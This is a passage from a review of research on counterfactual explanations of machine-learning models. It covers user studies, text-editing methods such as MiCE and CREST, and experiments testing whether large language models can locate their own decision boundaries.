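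The second experiment in *Relevant Irrelevance* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2024) used a real neural network that distinguishes ankle boots from sneakers. A generator made counterfactuals that stayed close to the original picture, and alterfactuals that changed it as much as possible, for example by changing the shoe's colour. To keep the alterfactuals from approaching the decision boundary, the researchers estimated the boundary in the network's second-to-last layer and penalized any change in distance from it. Both experiments had four groups of participants, who saw alterfactuals, counterfactuals, both or neither.

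| | Forged documents | Boots and sneakers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 113 | 131 |
| Predicting the decision | no significant difference | both groups with alterfactuals did better than the other two |
| Judging which features matter | people who saw only alterfactuals did best | no significant difference |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | no significant difference | no significant difference |

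The two experiments gave conflicting results on both measures of understanding. The researchers suggest that people already knew enough about shoes to judge which features mattered, and the group without explanations did do well on that question. This could explain why alterfactuals made no difference on that question, but not why they helped with predictions only in the second experiment.

Each positive result has problems. In the document experiment, the researchers moved anyone who had not opened a single explanation into the group without explanations. This undid the random assignment, and people who skip explanations may also pay less attention to the rest of the task. Judging from the published statistics, only about 45 of the 113 participants remained in the three explanation groups, with around 11 in the group that saw both kinds. That group's poor result, which the researchers attribute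 to information overload, is therefore very uncertain.

In the shoe experiment, the alterfactuals may have revealed the network's decision, which participants had to predict with the explanation in front of them. The generator had learned to make each alterfactual resemble real shoes of the class the network had chosen, so if the network had classified a sneaker as a boot, the alterfactual would tend to look like a boot. Participants who remembered that alterfactuals keep the decision the same could then answer "boot" without understanding why the network had chosen it. Counterfactuals also reveal the decision, by showing the class the network did not choose, but they looked so much like the originals that participants may have missed this. A test on new shoes without explanations would have shown whether participants had learned anything about the network.

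Neither experiment varied the distance between a counterfactual and the boundary. The document system had no probabilities, so a count of 51 was not a low-confidence case, even though it was as close to the threshold as possible. In the shoe experiment, the edits aimed to reverse the original probability, so a picture that the network classified as a boot with probability 0.95 was edited to be classified as a sneaker with probability 0.95. Confidence could differ between shoes, but no participant saw the same shoe edited to two different confidence levels.

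### What people wrongly infer

An explanation can also mislead people who understand it. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The participants saw predictions of disease risk with four kinds of explanation: a counterfactual, a chart of each feature's overall importance, a map of the decisions for different values of two features, and the model itself. The models were simple enough for the researchers to verify every explanation, so unfaithful explanations could not have caused wrong answers.

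For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer, one about something the explanation conveyed and one about something related that it left out. For example, in one counterfactual, a person would have been at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index of 30. This doesn't mean that glucose and body mass index are the most important features, but a reader could easily think so.

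With counterfactuals, 53% of participants judged the first kind of statement correctly, compared with 85% for the map, 68% for the chart and 50% for the model itself. For the second kind, 39% recognized that they could not infer the answer from the counterfactual. This was significantly better than for any of the other explanations, although random guessing would produce 33%. The low score on the first kind of statement makes this result less impressive, because some participants may have chosen "cannot infer" out of confusion about the counterfactual.

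These results support the earlier worry that people will discount evidence that an edit leaves unchanged. Most people who read about two changed features did not realize that the explanation did not show how important each feature was, so the applicant who hears about a smaller loan and a guarantor may well conclude that her past default hardly matters. But the experiment did not test whether people thought either change alone would be enough, which is the other mistake she might make.

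The result for the map matters to designers who want to show the whole transition between classes. A map shows where the boundary lies for two features, and people read it more accurately than any other explanation. But they were also more likely than readers of counterfactuals to draw conclusions it didn't support. Making the boundary easier to see may therefore help people answer questions about it while still leaving them with mistaken ideas about other things.

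People who wrongly drew a conclusion from missing information were more confident in their answers than people who recognized that the information was missing. This is a problem for studies that rely on ratings, because an explanation that makes people feel well informed may have misled them. The shoe experiment also showed this problem, as its groups were equally satisfied even though some predicted the network's decisions much better than others.

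Xuan and colleagues produced their counterfactuals with a method designed to give realistic and achievable changes, and did not compare edits at different distances from the boundary. Larger edits might cause more wrong inferences, because a search that continues past the boundary can add features that were not needed for the decision.

### Ranges and reliance

The 2026 study of house prices by Röber and colleagues found only weak evidence that ranges are better than single points. It also measured what people learned and how far they relied on the model. After seeing 20 houses with predictions and explanations, participants saw another 20 without either and estimated each house's price and what the model would predict. No group was significantly better than the others at either task, so any help the ranges gave while on screen did not carry over to new houses.

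In the last part, participants chose whether to estimate a price themselves or let the model do it, and a better score increased their chance of winning a gift card. People who had seen ranges chose the model significantly more often than people who had seen no explanation, but this effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Single counterfactuals made no significant difference in either case.

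Röber and colleagues reasonably interpret this choice as trust. But the model's quality never changed, so the experiment could not test whether people trusted the model only when trust was warranted. The insulin study shows that people may also follow bad advice.

Every explanation described a house that the model would value at €50,000 less, so the threshold was fixed. A single counterfactual was the closest point past the threshold, while a range had to lie completely past it, so the middle of the range was further past it. Any advantage of ranges could come from that extra distance, the additional information or both.

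### The comparison that is missing

A brief search found no experiment in which people saw the same items edited to different target confidences. Le and colleagues explained the model's confidence and compared this with giving no explanation, and the small studies of semi-factuals compared how useful people found different explanations. Wei and colleagues' research on ambiguous digits shows which pictures people disagree about, but the participants were naming digits, not learning about a network.

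Such an experiment would not be difficult to run. For example, the X-ray generator could produce two versions of each picture, one with a target probability of 0.55 and the other with 0.95. Each participant would see only one level, then predict the network's decisions about new, unedited X-rays. Using new cases would avoid the problem in the shoe experiment, where the explanation could reveal the answer. With about 64 people per group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the groups.

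Half of each group should also see the network's probability beside the picture. If people learned less from the version at 0.55 only when the probability was hidden, the missing probability would explain the difference, and designers could keep the borderline edit and show the probability with it. If people learned less even when they saw the probability, that would be much better evidence for continuing the edit into the target class.

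The researchers would also have to ask a separate group what they saw in each picture. Otherwise, a difference between 0.55 and 0.95 might only mean that people could see the larger edit but not the smaller one.

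## Edits to text and explanations written by language models

Mixed features are easier to find in text than in a picture because readers can see which phrases still support the old label. *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search* (Pope and Fern, 2021) includes a review that calls an episode of *Columbo* one of the best ever. The paper's method, CLOSS, changes "best" to "worst", which switches a sentiment classifier's label from positive to negative. The edited review still calls the plot ingenious and the supporting actors excellent.

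CLOSS uses a language model, a network that predicts words from their context, to propose replacements for each word in a text. It estimates how much each replacement would help in combination with others, then searches for a set that changes the classifier's decision and stops at the first one it finds. On film reviews averaging 57 words, it changed about 3% of the tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly two per review, and failed on about 4% of the reviews. Pope and Fern observed that CLOSS often changes one or two sentiment words while the rest of the review still supports the original label. They suggest that a few such words may trigger the decision and that the classifier ignores most of the text.

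If they are right, the remaining praise is evidence only for the reader, and the classifier may be confident. Suppose a review has a score of 2.5 for "positive", of which "best" contributes 2, and "worst" would contribute −3. Replacing "best" with "worst" lowers the score to −2.5 and raises the probability of "negative" from 0.08 to 0.92. This edit changes only one word, the fewest possible, but puts the review well inside the target class. A loan amount can be reduced by a dollar at a time, but there may be no word that moves a review just past the boundary. Pope and Fern counted failures and changed tokens but didn't measure the classifier's probability after the edit, so we don't know how many of their edits are borderline.

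### Masking words and refilling the gaps

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2021) introduced a method that several later ones build on.

1. It finds the tokens in the training texts that most affect the classifier's output, masks between 20% and 55% of each text and trains a language model to fill the gaps. The language model also sees the text's label, so it learns which words go with which label.
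2. To edit a new text, it masks the most influential tokens, gives the language model the target label and samples 15 ways of filling the gaps.
3. It uses bisection to look for the smallest share of masked tokens that changes the decision. The range is 0% to 55%, so the midpoint is 27.5%. If that is enough, the next share to try is 13.75%, and if not, 41.25%. Four such steps narrow the share to a range of about 3.4 percentage points.

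MiCE's edits flipped the decision for every film review, 99% of newsgroup posts and 92% of multiple-choice reading questions. They changed an average of 17%, 26% and 33% of the words, respectively. The edits are small but not strictly minimal, because the language model may fill a gap with a change that wasn't needed to flip the decision. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that part of an edit might be enough to flip it.

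In a comparison on 76 film reviews, people changed 15% of the words and MiCE changed 18%, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people changed. By contrast, people who corrected misread digits made much larger edits than most algorithms, so a preference for large edits may be specific to pictures. However, the film-review comparison included only reviews for which the human edit had changed the classifier's decision.

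In one film review, MiCE changed only the rating at the end, from 7/10 to 4/10. The classifier switched to negative, although Ross and colleagues describe the edited text as "overwhelmingly positive". They also examined 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review. When the target was negative, MiCE removed ratings such as 10/10 and 8/10 far more often than expected from their frequency in the reviews. The classifier had apparently learned to rely on the rating and could ignore the rest of the review.

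In this example, the leftover evidence is the most useful part of the explanation, at least for a developer. If the search had continued until the whole review sounded negative, the text would have been more natural, but the new rating would have been one of dozens of changes. A reader who doesn't suspect a fault in the classifier may still think the explanation is wrong.

### A confidence threshold for text

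Gilo and Markovitch (2024), in *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, let the user decide how confident the classifier must be. An edited text counts as a counterfactual only if the target class wins and its probability σ is above a threshold τ. Among the texts that qualify, the best is the one closest to the original. To guide the search, they estimate how far a candidate still has to go as

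max(0, (τ − σ)/τ).

If the target class has a probability of 0.6, this is zero at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.33 at a threshold of 0.9. At the higher threshold, the search has to continue.

In one of their examples, the original sentence calls a film "never dull", and the edited one reads "this beautifully animated epic is never entertaining". People may read the edited sentence as a negative review, because the reviewer was bored, or as a mixed one, because the reviewer admired the animation. With a threshold of 0.9, the search might also have had to replace "beautifully", which would leave only the negative reading.

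Gilo and Markovitch set the threshold for the target class's probability to 0.5 and did not compare other values, so their experiments don't show whether a higher threshold helps. With two classes, a threshold of 0.5 adds nothing to the requirement that the target class is the most probable. With three, it excludes some edits, since a class can be the most probable at 0.4.

People rated 50 original sentences and 50 edited ones from 1 to 5 for how much each seemed to be a film review. The originals averaged 3.66 and the edited sentences 3.33, a difference that was not statistically significant. The raters did not say whether the reviews were positive or negative, so the study didn't measure mixed features.

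### Does every phrase support the new label?

*CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) came closer to measuring them. It also masks words and refills the gaps, but it trains a separate network to choose which words to mask, and it masks a fixed share of the words instead of searching for the smallest share. Two doctoral students rated 50 film reviews edited by each method, without knowing which method had produced them. A review could get the top validity score of 5 only if every phrase clearly suggested the new label. By that standard, the edited *Columbo* review would lose points for praising the plot and the actors.

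The table compares the methods on film reviews. The edit distance runs from 0 (no change) to 1, and the next column shows how often a separate classifier assigned the target label. The students rated only human-written edits and the versions that masked half of the words.

| Who made the edits | Edit distance | Target label from a separate classifier | Students' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.14 | 93% | 4.60 |
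| MiCE with bisection | 0.20 | 72% | not rated |
| MiCE, half masked | 0.65 | 83% | 2.76 |
| CREST, 30% masked | 0.33 | 76% | not rated |
| CREST, half masked | 0.66 | 93% | 4.06 |

For both methods, the separate classifier was more likely to assign the intended label when the edits were larger. Treviso and colleagues conclude that keeping edits strictly minimal lowers their quality. But people made the smallest edits and got the best scores, so choosing the right words matters more than changing many of them, and a small edit can still leave little evidence for the old label.

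The rated version of MiCE changed about as much of the text as CREST did, so its low rating is not evidence against small edits. On pairs of short sentences, where there is less room for leftover evidence, the ratings were much closer: 4.89 for human edits, 4.89 for CREST and 4.35 for MiCE.

A phrase's meaning depends on the words around it, so it is sometimes hard to tell which label the phrase supports. One reviewer called a film "pure trash" and said that 17 years later, "I'm still screwed up from it". MiCE changed the opening to "it's a great movie" and kept the ending, which can now read as praise for a film that made a deep impression.

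The ratings also measure only how consistently a review supports its new label, not what a reader learns about the classifier. MiCE's change from 7/10 to 4/10 would get a poor rating, even though it exposed a fault in the classifier.

### Language models that edit their own inputs

A large language model, such as the ones behind chatbots, can classify an input and then write its own counterfactual. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether such explanations are valid and minimal. Minimality is hard to measure in free text, because nobody can check every possible sentence, so they used three small prediction tasks with a limited number of inputs:

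- whether a person earns more than $50,000, given their age and education (1,920 inputs)
- whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 inputs)
- whether a patient has heart disease, given their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 inputs)

They described every input in words and recorded each model's answer, correct or not, which gave them the model's complete decision boundary. They then asked the model to revise each input so that its answer would be the opposite, and looked up the answer it had already given for the revised input. In a separate version, they asked for the smallest revision that would change the answer and explained how they would measure its size.

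The measure was Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results. In one example, the model DeepSeek-R1 70B reduced a house from 8,000 to 2,000 square feet, from four bathrooms to two and from three floors to two, and left its one bedroom alone. Areas range from 500 to 10,000 square feet, and bathrooms and floors each range from 1 to 4, so the distance is

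(6,000/9,500 + 0 + 2/3 + 1/3)/4 = 0.41.

The excess distance is this number minus the distance to the nearest input with the opposite answer. For example, if a house of 7,500 square feet would have been enough to change the answer, the nearest such input would be 0.01 away and the excess would be 0.39.

In each cell of the next table, the number before the slash comes from requests that did not mention size, and the number after it comes from requests for the smallest edit. Each percentage is the share of edits that changed the model's answer. The last row averages the excess distance over the seven models, counting only edits that worked.

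| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99% / 50% | 100% / 15% | 100% / 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% / 15% | 100% / 10% | 100% / 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89% / 11% | 92% / 13% | 94% / 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93% / 10% | 78% / 21% | 91% / 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% / 67% | 100% / 18% | 100% / 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% / 52% | 100% / 19% | 100% / 19% |
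| o3 | 100% / 50% | 100% / 40% | 100% / 32% |
| Average excess distance | 0.13 / 0.02 | 0.36 / 0.03 | 0.36 / 0.02 |

When the request did not mention the size of the edit, the models' edits nearly always changed their answer but went far past the boundary. To make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest possible value for all four features in 46% of cases. Such an edit is a valid counterfactual, but it shows almost nothing about where o3's boundary lies. On average, only 3% of the edits made without a mention of size were as small as possible.

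When Mayne and colleagues asked models for the smallest edit that would change their answer, the models usually made edits that were too small to change it. On average, 15% of the edits were exactly minimal, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. The edits that did change the answer were very close to minimal, but this is partly a selection effect. A model that always makes tiny edits succeeds only when the original input is already near the boundary, where the minimal edit is also tiny.

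### "If only" when the truth is "even if"

An edit that leaves the model's decision unchanged is a semi-factual, even if the model calls it a counterfactual. Mayne and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a man with a blood pressure of 135 and explains that it would have predicted a low risk at 110. If the model still predicts a high risk at 110, the true explanation is that even lowering the man's blood pressure to 110 would not have changed the prediction. When they asked for the smallest edit that would change the decision, an average of 64% of the explanations about income, 80% about house prices and 73% about heart disease were semi-factuals.

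If the patient believes such an explanation, he would probably conclude that blood pressure decided the prediction, because counterfactuals tend to strengthen people's belief in a cause. But the edit is evidence that other factors kept the prediction the same. He might also work hard to lower his blood pressure and find that the prediction doesn't change.

These failed edits may have fallen just short of the decision boundary or far short of it. Mayne and colleagues point out that their measure leaves out invalid edits, so it can't show which.

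The simplest safeguard is to give the edited input to the model in a new conversation, without its earlier answer, and to word the explanation according to the result. The two kinds of request can also be combined, because one tends to stop short of the boundary and the other to overshoot it. Suppose a model values a house above $1.5 million at 8,000 square feet and below it at 2,000, all else equal. If areas come in steps of 500, the answer could change in twelve places. Bisection finds the right one with four more questions, provided the answer changes only once. The result is reliable because it comes from testing the model rather than from the model's own account of its boundary.

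### Why the models miss

The task would be impossible if the boundary were unstable, so Mayne and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 wordings. The answers varied only in a narrow region around the boundary, and 91% of the failed edits failed under every wording. Difficulty with the distance measure does not fully explain the failures either. o3 and the two DeepSeek models correctly identified which of four houses was closest to a given one at least 98% of the time, but they still missed the boundary. The other four models were right 58% to 72% of the time, so poor arithmetic may have contributed to their errors.

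The most likely cause is that the models do not predict their own answers. In 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning, none considered whether an edit would change the model's own decision. The reasoning relied on general knowledge, such as that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price, and often referred to the classifier as if it were a different system. Instructing the model to predict its own answer for at least five candidate edits raised the share of valid edits only from 21% to 23%. Mayne and colleagues note that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

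### Newer studies and older models

The newest of the seven models, o3 and GPT-4.1, were released in April 2025, so the percentages may be out of date. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its results, which is a reason to doubt that progress alone has solved the problem. But they compared only seven models, from several companies. A current model that can test its candidate edits on a copy of itself could probably avoid most of these mistakes.

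In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models' own answers would change. The models came from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families and ranged from about 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Larger models succeeded much more often. The correlation between size and success rate was 0.87, and each doubling in size went with an increase of about 12 percentage points in that rate. Larger models also more often edited words that people had marked as important.

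This contradicts the earlier results less than it seems to. Swapping "terrible" for "great" may change a model's answer even if the edit was made without information about where the model's decision boundary lies. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close the edits were to the original texts, but could not check whether a smaller edit would have worked. The study is also weak evidence about current models, because both model families predate it.

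They also found that a prompt can make explanations look more convincing without making them more faithful. Telling the models to identify the key evidence before editing it made the edits smaller and matched people's choices better, but the edits changed the models' answers less often.

Other researchers ask whether a model's explanation helps people predict the model's answers to related questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes this as a test of faithfulness and argues that such explanations help. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations improved predictions by both people and language models acting as judges, but how much depended on how the researchers had constructed the related questions. An explanation can pass this test without locating the boundary. For example, "Larger houses cost more" helps a reader predict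 the answer for a mansion, but not for a house close to the threshold.

All these tests depend on the model giving consistent answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that the same input can produce different answers on different runs, and that even removing a comma can change the result. This matters most near the decision boundary. A single check in a new conversation may be enough for an edit far from the boundary, but for a borderline edit it is safer to repeat the question several times and report how often the answer changed.

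The results for CLOSS, MiCE and CREST come from even older classifiers, mostly small networks trained for a single task. A current language model may be much less likely to label a glowing review negative because of one word or a rating of 4/10. If so, the smallest edits that change its label would have to alter more of the text and leave less evidence for the old label, but none of these studies tested that.
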